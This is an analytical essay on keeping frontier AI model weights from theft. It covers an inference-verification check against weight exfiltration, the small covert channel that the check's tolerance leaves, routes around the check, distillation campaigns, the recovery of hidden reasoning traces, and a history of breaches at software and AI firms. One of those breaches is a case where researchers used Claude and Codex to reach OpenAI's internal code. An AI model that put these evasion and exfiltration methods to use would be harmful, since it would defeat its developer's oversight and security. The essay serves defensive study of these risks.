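A company with a busy service has to let a lot of traffic out, but it can check whether its model would have written the answers it sends. Karvonen suggested flagging text to which a reference language model assigns a low probability, since encoded weights would usually look strange. But a skilled attacker can hide data in natural-sounding sentences, so Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter check in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*.

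The paper assumes that the attacker fully controls the inference server, which holds the weights and runs the model, and can change any answer it sends. An accomplice outside can send queries and read the answers. The queries and answers all pass through a separate gateway.

The check relies on how language models write. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server uses a random number to pick one. These random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, and anyone with the seed can generate them again. The same model with the same prompt and seed should therefore write almost the same answer every time, and an attacker who changes words to hide data will usually cause a mismatch. The check works as follows:

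1. The gateway records each prompt and answer, along with the seed and the version of the model.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of these records and runs them through a trusted copy of the model.
3. For every token in the answer, it calculates how likely an honest server would have been to choose that token with that seed.
4. The security team investigates large discrepancies.

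Checking an answer takes less computation than writing it, because the verification server already has the full text and can process every position at once. The server also needs to check only a sample of messages. If an attacker tampers with 1% of messages, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one tampered message.

Even without tampering, a model's answers to the same prompt and seed don't always match, because computers round off numbers and a busy server may add them up in a different order each time, which occasionally changes the choice of token. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times, and found that the answers diverged at about 5% of the points where they could have. The check has to tolerate such differences, so an attacker can hide a small amount of data in them. A position where the check would accept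 only one token can carry no hidden data, and a position where it would accept two can carry at most one bit, compared with about 16 bits if any token would do.

They measured this limit on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker who wanted to pass the check could use less than 0.5% of the output's capacity to carry data. This would slow a theft more than 200-fold. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1 terabyte a day would take over 200 days instead of one.

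If the attacker can compress the file to a tenth of its size, the time would fall further, to about 20 days. But the one-day starting point assumes the attacker can fill all of the service's traffic with stolen data, which is very generous to the attacker.

Rinberg and colleagues prove a tighter limit that applies when the accomplice does not know the seed, the attacker has little time to search for convenient answers, and the randomness for each token depends on the text before it. If a fraction p of positions have q acceptable tokens and the rest have only one, hidden data cannot much exceed p × log₂ q bits per token. Their experiments suggest p = 0.02 and q = 2, which gives 0.02 bits per token. At that rate, a trillion tokens a day could carry about 2.5 gigabytes of stolen data, so the 2-terabyte file would take 800 days, or 80 if compressed tenfold. They warn that an attacker might find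 prompts that produce more acceptable alternatives than usual.

The false-alarm rate, the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly flags, is unclear. The paper gives it as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If a company checked a trillion tokens a day, 1% would mean 10 billion false alarms and 0.01% would mean 100 million. Checking a sample would reduce these numbers, but staff still could not investigate individual tokens. The company would have to combine the results for each user or machine and set a rule for when to act, which Rinberg and colleagues deliberately leave open.

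The method also works only if the verification server is uncompromised and the records are complete and protected from tampering. The attacker must not be able to choose the random numbers or predict which messages the server will check. An intruder skilled enough to take over the inference server might also get into these systems, but they should be easier to protect because the verification server can run simple code slowly and send out almost nothing.

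An attacker who doesn't care about detection might send the weights as fast as possible and hope to finish before anyone reacts. An egress cap limits the transfer speed, so detection and the cap work better together. The company could also hold back each answer until it passes the check, but customers would wait longer.

### Routes that avoid these limits

Rinberg and colleagues exclude several routes from their analysis. Their check cannot stop someone from copying weights through a developer's laptop, stealing the hardware, or sending signals through the timing of answers, and it does not prevent customers from copying a model's abilities through ordinary queries. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes attackers who read weights from a rented machine's memory through its hardware or neighbouring computers, without touching the software that writes the answers.

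A thief could also get around the size problem by stealing an encrypted backup from a less protected system. The thief would then only need to take the decryption key from the main servers, and the key would fit under any practical cap. File size doesn't protect knowledge of how to train models either, which RAND notes can leak through conversations or a visible screen.

An attacker inside the data centre could also secretly run the model there without stealing the weights. Greenblatt thought this could cause huge problems but would probably be much less bad than losing the weights. He thought a developer could make it hard to do for long without being noticed.

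Someone can still carry the file out, since 2 terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive. Greenblatt nevertheless thought forcing thieves to use physical methods would be a big win. A thief would then need someone at the data centre and could not do everything remotely from another country.

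## What a thief gains, and what can be copied without the weights

Hackers who use Claude on Anthropic's servers leave records. Anthropic learned of the operations it described in September 2026 from those records, and it could stop them by closing accounts. If those hackers had their own copy of the weights, Anthropic would have no accounts to close and would probably not know what they were doing. The hackers would also avoid the safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Claude Fable or Mythos, its strongest models, and credits safeguards that greatly reduce what those models will do for a hacker. At least some of those safeguards probably work only while Anthropic runs the model.

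The thief could also train out the refusals that remain in the weights, as Ladish's group did with Llama 2. This would cost more for a much larger model but still take very little data compared with the original training. Published weights have the same weakness. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that once a developer publishes a model, others can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it.

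A stolen model may be more dangerous than a published one with similar test scores. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI deliberately made its model of that name worse at writing working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) before publishing the weights. A developer that expects to keep its weights secret and rely on classifiers has less reason to do this.

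The thief can also build on the model. For example, they could train it further on military data or use it to teach smaller models that are cheaper to run. Unlike a customer, they would see all of its reasoning and the probability it gives to every possible next word. RAND notes that weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them.

### The computers and software a thief needs

Developers of closed models rarely publish their size, so Kimi K3.1 Pro will have to stand in for them here. It has 3 trillion weights, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. To run at a useful speed, a model needs all its weights in the chips' memory at once, so the minimum number of chips is

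chips = (number of weights × bytes per weight) ÷ (memory per chip × share of memory left for weights)

The table below is based on rough assumptions: each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory (typical of a top-end chip in 2025), a quarter of that is set aside for the text the model is working on, and each server holds eight chips and costs $500,000. Prices in particular vary a lot.

| Bits per weight | Size of the model | Chips | Servers | Cost |
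|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 terabytes | 42 | 6 | $3 million |
| 8 | 3 terabytes | 21 | 3 | $1.5 million |
| 4 | 1.5 terabytes | 11 | 2 | $1 million |

Even the most expensive option costs less than a third of the $10 million that RAND allows for an ordinary state operation (OC4). A criminal group could instead rent three servers for about $2,300 a day, at $4 per chip per hour.

The thief's use of three servers depends on how fast they run. If each chip produces 500 tokens a second, an estimate that could easily be off by a factor of several, the servers would produce about a billion tokens a day. That is enough to run 100 AI agents around the clock if each uses 10 million tokens a day. A spy agency looking for software flaws could do a lot with 100 agents, but a government that wanted to automate AI research would want far more, plus chips for their experiments. Producing a trillion tokens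 a day at the same speed would take about 23,000 chips.

Computing power is therefore a much tighter limit on a state that wants to overtake the developer than on a thief who wants to do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, so the 10% figure understates what they can use. But if China stole an American model, American developers could probably still run many more copies of it.

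The thief also needs software to run the model efficiently. RAND counts the know-how for this as a separate asset from the weights, and a thief without it might get far fewer tokens from each chip. A model designed for the developer's own chips may also need converting to run on others. These problems are unlikely to stop good engineers. Cloud companies regularly get new open-weight models running, although the developer helps them by publishing the architecture.

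A stolen model falls behind as its developer releases better ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher and writer Raschka (2026) compared models on a common index of test results. Claude Fable 5 had reached at least 323 points by early June 2026, Fable 5.1 had reached at least 337 by early September, and Fable 5.2 was leading with 368 on 3 December. Someone who stole Fable 5 in June would have been two versions behind by December, unless they had improved it or broken in again.

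### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, doesn't require a break-in at all. A company that wants to copy a rival's model this way typically does the following:

1. It chooses the abilities it wants, such as programming, and writes a large number of prompts that call for them.
2. It sends the prompts to the stronger model, known as the teacher, usually from many accounts so that none stands out.
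3. It collects the answers and discards the bad ones, such as programs that fail their tests.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to give the same answers.
5. It tests the student and writes more prompts for whatever it still does badly.

In the fourth step, the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability that the student gives to that token after seeing the prompt and the answer so far. The loss is small when the student would have been likely to write the teacher's answer itself. Developers do the same with their own models to make cheaper versions, and there is nothing improper about that.

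The copy is partial for several reasons. The student learns mainly what the copier thought to ask about. The teacher calculates a probability for every token it might write next, but the copier usually sees only the token the teacher chose. Most companies also hide the model's full reasoning and show customers a short summary. And the student has to be a good model already, since a few billion tokens of answers can't replace the trillions on which a large model is first trained.

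In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale. Fox News reported that Anthropic's complaint involved 24,000 fake accounts. According to Just Security, an online law and security policy journal, MiniMax alone had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, and a single proxy network, which passes on requests and hides who sent them, had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, MiniMax collected about 13 billion, perhaps a thousandth of the data used in a large model's first stage of training. But the later stages, in which a model learns to reason and carry out tasks, use much less data, and good examples are far more valuable in them.

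In September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies say that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

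That last claim is harder to establish than the copying itself. The agencies write that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Going by Raschka's dates, Fable 5 came out in early June 2026 and K3 in July, so any copying must have happened within about seven weeks and can have affected only the later part of K3's training. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period. Perhaps the agencies had later versions of V3 in mind.

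Moonshot has replied that K3's progress came mainly from its own improvements to the architecture. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) relayed that reply in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (the title asks whether K3.1 Pro has saved face for Chinese models), and argued that copying can't explain all of the progress because Moonshot improved K3 even after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation. This is a fair point against the claim that Moonshot only copied, but the defences may not have stopped all distillation, or Moonshot may have used data it already had. Improving the architecture also doesn't rule out training on answers from another company's model.

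It is also uncertain how much money distillation saves. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for V3's final training run. The NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. RAND points out that it also leaves out earlier research and experiments, and that analysts estimate DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. It seems that distillation made DeepSeek's research programme cheaper, but that DeepSeek still needed a large one.

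Hiding a model's reasoning was supposed to make distillation harder, since a student model learns more from a worked solution than from an answer alone. Researchers have found ways around this. In August 2026, The Stack reported on a paper in which eight researchers recovered hidden reasoning from several companies' models. In October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the security firm Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's software that let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. Developers can fix flaws like these, but they can't undo the theft of a model's weights.

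A distilled copy may also lack the teacher's safeguards, because the copier chooses which behaviour to imitate. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned of copies that "appear to match" American models at a fraction of the cost and without their guardrails. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, reviewed dozens of Chinese papers and found military and public security applications of models built partly by distillation. A partial copy may be good enough for these uses.

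The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and share what they find with one another. They also suggest that companies subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers, to make the data less useful. That could hurt honest customers who look suspicious. Vetting customers more strictly would also help.

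Closing off other ways to copy a model may also make stealing its weights more attractive. While distillation is cheap and fairly safe, a company that wants to catch up has little reason to risk a break-in. If distillation stops working, stealing the weights may be the next best option, so developers should improve weight security as they block distillation. The same applies to an unreleased model. Outsiders can't query it, so they have to steal the weights, get an insider to copy its answers, or learn how the developer built it.

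### Stealing the methods instead

RAND calls the know-how behind a model "algorithmic insights." These include better architectures, better ways to prepare data, and techniques for improving a model after its initial training or running it faster. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

A thief who steals the weights gets one model they can use immediately, while a thief who steals the methods must train a model first but can use them in every model they train from then on. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes a model much more useful by training it on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen the idea before it was published could have improved every language model they built afterwards. They would still have needed chips, data and skilled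 engineers, so stolen methods are most useful to a state or company that already has a serious AI programme.

Ideas are much harder to guard than a file. An important idea may fit in a few sentences, which is too little data for a limit on outgoing data to stop. It exists in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and many engineers need to know it to do their jobs. Outsiders can sometimes work it out from how a product behaves. Participants in RAND's study said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which is behind most of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

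RAND took the 38 routes to model weights from its earlier study and added six that matter specifically for insights, making 44. The new ones include watching someone's screen over their shoulder, drawing an employee out in conversation, relying on what former employees remember, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets. The 20 experts RAND consulted worried most about people giving information away, often unintentionally. They thought even amateurs (OC1) could use several routes, including exposed passwords, wrongly configured systems and former employees. An AI coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may also reveal a project to employees who aren't supposed to know about it.

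The study defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each corresponding to the attacker class with the same number. These levels build on the security levels for weights, so a company has to protect the underlying model before the extra measures help much.

| Level | What it mainly involves |
|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Ordinary good security practice, with little disruption to work |
| ISL3 | Formal classification of secrets, programmes against insider threats, separated networks and checks on suppliers |
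| ISL4 and ISL5 | Isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication |

At each higher security level, fewer people know the whole of any important method. This is a problem for a research company, whose staff make progress partly by sharing their findings. RAND expects the conflict between security and productivity to be worse for insights than for weights, and thinks the top two levels may need government help. A company might reasonably protect its weights more strictly than its insights, but it would then be relying on its rivals not having the chips and people to rebuild the model, which is a poor assumption about a major power.

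Insights also lose value over time, because competitors may discover the same thing independently. RAND notes that some give an advantage for only a few weeks. A stolen idea is worth most when nobody else is close to finding it, but the company that owns it may not know whether anyone is close.

### When a free model is only months behind

Stealing a model may seem hardly worth the trouble when anyone can download one that is nearly as good. Raschka measured the gap by looking up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score. A closed model had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days before Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. When K3.1 Pro first became available in October, without its weights, it scored 55 on another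 widely used index, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this the first time a model planned for open release had come so close.

The objection is a good one for a model that the developer has already released. Someone who stole Claude Fable 5.1 on the day it came out would have had about two months before anyone could download a model with the same score, so most criminals would do better to wait. Open-weight models are already useful to them. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

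The gap is wider for some abilities than these averages suggest. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, another Epoch AI analysis, found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. In July, AISI put the gap at four to seven months. It later found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three simulated networks. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten on those with secret questions. The exact numbers will have changed since, but public scores may still make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are, because developers can prepare for public tests.

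A theft also takes away a few months that can be valuable to defenders. AISI treats the gap as advance notice of what anyone will soon be able to use without safeguards, and software companies can use the time to fix flaws.

The bigger problem with the objection is that it compares publicly available models. Raschka cautions that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a state would be most interested in those. If distillation has helped open-weight developers keep up, as the American agencies believe, those developers may also fall further behind a model that nobody outside the company can query.

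A lead of three months could also become much more important if AI speeds up AI research. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that distillation lets Chinese developers lock in gains just as AI may be about to accelerate its own development (CNAS 2026). It noted that MiniMax already claims one of its models helped with its own training. Stolen weights would give these developers an even larger advantage at that point.

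RAND's figures imply that better methods multiply the effective computing power behind frontier models by about three each year, and bigger training runs multiply it by another five, for a total of fifteen. At that rate, a three-month lead gives roughly a twofold advantage in effective computing power (15^0.25). If AI made methods improve ten times as fast while training runs grew at the same pace as before, the same lead would give about a 23-fold advantage (3^2.5 × 5^0.25). Followers still three months behind would then be much further behind in ability, and a stolen copy would close most of that gap at once.

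The tenfold figure is only an illustration. Experiments take chips and time, so research may speed up by much less than the AI's own working speed would suggest. Followers will also have AI to help them and might catch up sooner. Even if the reply is right, a state that stole the model once wouldn't stay level for long with a rival that had several times as many chips. But it would start from the frontier, possibly before the developer had finished testing whether the model was safe.

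## The record of break-ins, in software and at AI developers

No frontier developer has publicly confirmed a theft of its model weights. How reassuring this is depends on how quickly organisations notice skilled intruders and whether they disclose the break-ins. AI companies have been major targets for only a few years, so the best evidence on both points comes from software companies and intelligence agencies.

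### Break-ins outside AI

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy compiled a list of high-stakes breaches. Such a list leaves out failed attacks, so it can't show how often skilled attackers succeed. It is more useful for learning how attackers got in and how long their victims took to find out.

SolarWinds makes software that organisations use to monitor their networks. Russian intelligence got into its systems, possibly as early as January 2019, and the company never found out for certain how. The intruders reached the machines that assemble its software and hid a backdoor in an update, which went to about 18,000 customers from March 2020. They then chose which of these customers to spy on. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies that they broke into.

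Nobody understood what was happening until December 2020. The security firm FireEye noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account, and traced the intrusion to the SolarWinds update. By then the attackers had stolen the tools FireEye uses to test its clients' defences. *Wired* later reported that the Justice Department had spotted odd traffic from one of its SolarWinds servers in May 2020 and called in outside experts, but none of them understood what the traffic meant.

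The National Security Agency lost hacking tools, which are closer to model weights in that a thief can use them directly. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began posting the tools online. The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, so someone may have had them for up to three years. Nobody has publicly established how the tools leaked or when the agency found out. Two insiders went to prison for taking classified material home during those years, but prosecutors did not accuse either of supplying the group. In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, which exploits a flaw in Windows. Within a month, other people had built it into WannaCry, a self-spreading program that disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

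In spring 2016, a CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, copied a large part of the agency's collection of hacking tools. An internal task force found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. The system kept such poor records of user activity that the task force could say only that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. A 2-terabyte file of AI model weights would fit well within that range. The CIA learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the files. The task force wrote that if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

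Microsoft's customers include much of the US government, and foreign governments have broken into the company repeatedly. In 2023, Chinese hackers read the email of the US commerce secretary, the ambassador to China and about 500 other people. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, the hackers had obtained a digital key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which prove that a user has logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it years before the attack. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made it work for government accounts too.

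The State Department noticed the intruders after about a month, when they had already downloaded some 60,000 of its emails. It caught them because it had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own rule for searching them. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and reported that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had got the key.

A few months later, the Russian group behind the SolarWinds attack got into Microsoft by guessing the password of an old test account that had no second login step. The group read the email of senior managers and of security staff who were investigating the group. Microsoft noticed in January 2024, after about seven weeks. In March, Microsoft said the group had used information from the emails to reach some of the company's source code and internal systems.

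In at least three of these five cases, the victim learned of the break-in from somebody else. FireEye told SolarWinds, the State Department told Microsoft, and the CIA heard from WikiLeaks. The intruders in the SolarWinds and Microsoft cases also had to keep returning to other people's computers to collect new information, which gave defenders more chances to catch them. Someone who has copied a model's weights can run them on their own computers without ever returning, so the developer's best chance of noticing is during the theft.

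The comparison with Microsoft is too pessimistic in one respect. Model weights are much larger than emails or source code, so their theft is easier to detect if the developer monitors the data leaving its network.

### What has happened at AI developers

Security incidents at AI companies differ a lot, though news reports tend to call them all hacks. In a theft, someone takes material without permission, either by breaking in or by abusing a job at the company. In a leak, someone who legitimately has the material passes it on. Sometimes the company itself exposes material through carelessness. Security researchers also break in, but they do it to find and report flaws. The table lists the main publicly known cases caused by people.

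| When | Company | What happened | Kind | What got out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | NovelAI | Hackers entered its code repositories | Theft | Source code and weights of image models |
| 2022–2023 | Google | An engineer copied files for his own ventures | Theft by an insider | Designs of chips and data centre software |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | A hacker entered an employee forum | Theft | Discussions of its technology |
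| March 2023 | Meta | Someone posted LLaMA online | Leak | Weights |
| January 2024 | Mistral | A customer's employee posted a model | Leak | Weights of an older model |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | A database was open to the internet | Carelessness | Chat logs and keys, exposed |
| Spring 2025 | xAI | An employee published an access key | Carelessness | Use of private models, exposed |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | Hackers breached an analytics supplier | Theft | Some customers' names and emails |
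| March 2026 | Anthropic | A software release included too much | Carelessness | Source code of Claude Code |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Malware reached two employees' devices | Theft | A few credentials |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Hacktron reached private code | Testing, partly authorised | Proof of access only |
| By October 2026 | OpenAI | A former employee allegedly hid a recorder | Alleged spying by an insider | Not publicly known |
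| October 2026 | Fireworks AI | Criminals broke in twice | Theft | Secrets, billing records and datasets |

### From 2022 to 2024

NovelAI, a small company that sells tools for writing stories and making pictures, confirmed in October 2022 that intruders had got into its code repositories. The stolen files, which then spread online, included the private weights of its image generator. NovelAI had built the generator on Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download, so the theft had little effect on the balance of power in AI.

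A few months later, a hacker got into a forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. According to the *New York Times*, which broke the story in July 2024, the hacker took details of the company's technology from the discussions but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* notes that the company told its employees but never the public. OpenAI thought the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and did not tell the FBI either. Tarantola reported in Digital Trends that OpenAI later strengthened its security and set up a safety and security committee.

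The break-in mattered more for OpenAI's methods than for its weights, because the forum contained written conversations of the kind that worried RAND's experts. It is also the clearest example of a leading developer keeping a break-in from the public. The news came out more than a year later, only because people talked to a newspaper.

Meta's first LLaMA models leaked without a break-in. In February 2023 the company announced that it would give the weights to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people kept sharing them, and within days enthusiasts were running a compressed version of the smallest model on their laptops. The leak is weak evidence about the security of guarded servers, because Meta had given the weights to many people it barely knew, which no company would do with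 a model it wanted to keep secret. But Meta's failure to stop the sharing is good evidence that a developer can't get its weights back once they are out.

The French company Mistral had a similar experience in January 2024, when an unfamiliar model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed version of one of the company's older models, and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The copy contained a watermark, but this did not help Mistral recover it. Larger developers face a similar risk from copies held outside the company, since several of them run their models in cloud companies' data centres.

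The best documented theft from a leading AI developer is the one at Google, because the case went to trial. Linwei Ding joined the company in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. In May 2022 he began copying confidential documents about Google's AI chips and the systems that make thousands of them work together on one model. According to the indictment, he escaped notice by pasting the text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. Meanwhile he became chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. While he was in China, he had a colleague scan his badge at Google's entrance so that he would seem to be at work.

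Google became suspicious in December 2023, about 19 months after the copying began, when it noticed him uploading more files from China. It then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that the documents weren't secret, because thousands of Google employees could open them.

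Ding did not take any weights, and prosecutors did not show that a Chinese agency had sent him. The case still suggests how long an insider with no special training can copy files undetected from a company with one of the best-resourced security teams in the industry. RAND puts such insiders in its middle class of attackers (OC3). But Ding took text, which he could retype or paste in small pieces, and that method would not work for a file of several terabytes.

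### 2025 and 2026

Several of the newer cases resulted from carelessness. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that one of DeepSeek's databases was open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats. That spring, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had published a key to the company's systems on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone who found it could use dozens of xAI's private models, including unreleased ones. A security firm had warned the employee in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, by including a debugging file in a routine release. The company attributed this to human error.

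As far as anyone knows, none of these mistakes put a frontier model's weights on the internet. The xAI key let people query the models, as a customer would. But each company failed at something basic, and xAI took about two months to act on a warning.

Two intrusions affected OpenAI through outside software and services. In November 2025, hackers stole data from Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyse how customers used its website. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the data included some customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no payment details or customer prompts. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. In May 2026, attackers put malware into TanStack, a set of tools that many web developers use, and it infected two OpenAI employees' devices. According to The Hacker News, the malware accessed a limited number of internal code repositories and stole some credentials.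 OpenAI said that the malware took no other code or information and that the company found no damage to its production systems or intellectual property.

The credentials are the main worry because a password or key is often the first thing an attacker needs for the next step. OpenAI said it isolated the affected systems after noticing the activity. A company can also revoke a stolen credential, unlike stolen weights.

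International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 23 July 2026 the security firm Hacktron found a flaw connected to Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's public help forum. Hacktron's three researchers used the flaw to take over the forum's server. A second weakness, in OpenAI's own login system, then let them into several employees' accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One of these accounts was connected to the company's internal code. To show that they could, the researchers told Codex to propose a harmless change to that code, then stopped.

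All this took less than 72 hours. Much depended on which AI model the researchers used, according to 李 in *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了*. They started with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which struggled to turn the first flaw into a reliable attack. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and it produced a working attack within hours. Hacktron reported its findings on 25 July, and OpenAI fixed the weakness on its side the same day. The story became public only in September.

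OpenAI had authorised only part of this. It pays outsiders who report flaws in its own systems, but that programme did not cover the forum. It paid Hacktron $6,500 and said the award was for the flaw on OpenAI's side, not for what the researchers did to Discourse.

The researchers avoided reading sensitive code, so they did not find out how far they could have gone. A spy would have read as much as possible, to learn how OpenAI trains its models and to look for passwords. A spy might also have tried to alter the code, as the SolarWinds attackers did, though OpenAI's staff would normally review a proposed change before accepting it. Nothing in the published accounts shows that the researchers could have reached the weights. The researchers did show that an attacker can get into a company through an employee's AI assistant, because whoever controls the assistant's account can use whatever the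 employee has connected to it. 李 mentions email, shared documents and internal chat as other typical connections.

Insiders have also remained a concern. In October 2026 the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI employee and Saudi national, and accused him of hiding a recording device in the company's San Francisco offices. The Hacker News reports that court filings describe WhatsApp contact between him and a member of the Saudi royal family. He has not been convicted, and the contact does not show that he was working for the Saudi government. A microphone could have captured ideas but not a model's weights.

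According to Constantin, Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure its employees. RAND's experts thought that only states had much chance of placing an agent as an employee. Fake applicants are not necessarily spies, though. The FBI has warned for years about North Koreans who take remote jobs under false names to earn money for their government, although some have also stolen their employers' data.

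### The closest case to a new weight theft

The second *International AI Safety Report* stated that there were no known cases of confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The NovelAI case seems to be an exception, if a small company's image generator counts. The statement was true for frontier models, and no case made public in the following year has changed that.

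The closest case is a pair of break-ins at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks discovered the first break-in on 6 October 2026 and blamed a well-known criminal group, which took account details, billing information and secrets that grant access to other systems. Later that month, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. They used it to reach those machines, ran their own program on them, and obtained datasets and "other AI-related data".

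That phrase could include model weights, but Fireworks did not say so. Even if it does, the weights may not have been worth much. Notion, a workplace software company and one of the affected customers, used Fireworks to run open-weight models, which anyone can already download. The theft of a version that a customer had trained on its own data would hurt that customer, but the stolen model would not be a frontier model.

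Fireworks linked its break-ins to a wave of what Google's security researchers call LLMjacking, in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and often resell it. Some victims have run up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day. This helps explain why criminals have not gone after weights more often. A hijacked account lets them use a top model immediately, without needing their own chips or paying for it. They lose access when the victim notices, but they can hijack another account. The criminals who attacked about thirty AI companies also wanted access, in their case to an unreleased Claude model. Outsiders have sometimes used restricted models, in Anthropic's case through a contractor, but this did not give them the weights.

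### How much the absence of a confirmed theft shows

A theft enters the public record only if the victim notices it and somebody makes it public. Both are much more likely with some thieves than others. The weights taken from NovelAI, Meta and Mistral all ended up on the internet, which revealed that they had been taken. Extortionists have to tell their victims what they have taken. A spy agency has strong reasons to keep a theft secret, and the victim may never find out.

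Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let π be the chance that a certain kind of thief has stolen a frontier model's weights, as estimated before looking at the public record. Let d be the chance that such a theft would be public by now. If the record contains no such theft, the chance that one has happened falls to

π(1 − d) ÷ (1 − πd)

Suppose π is 30%. For thieves who would publish the weights or demand a ransom, d might be 90%, and the chance falls to about 4%. For a spy agency, d might be only 10%, and the chance falls to about 28%, so the clean record barely changes the estimate. These inputs are guesses, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of them. The record is good evidence that nobody has stolen a frontier model and published it, but very weak evidence that no state has stolen one.

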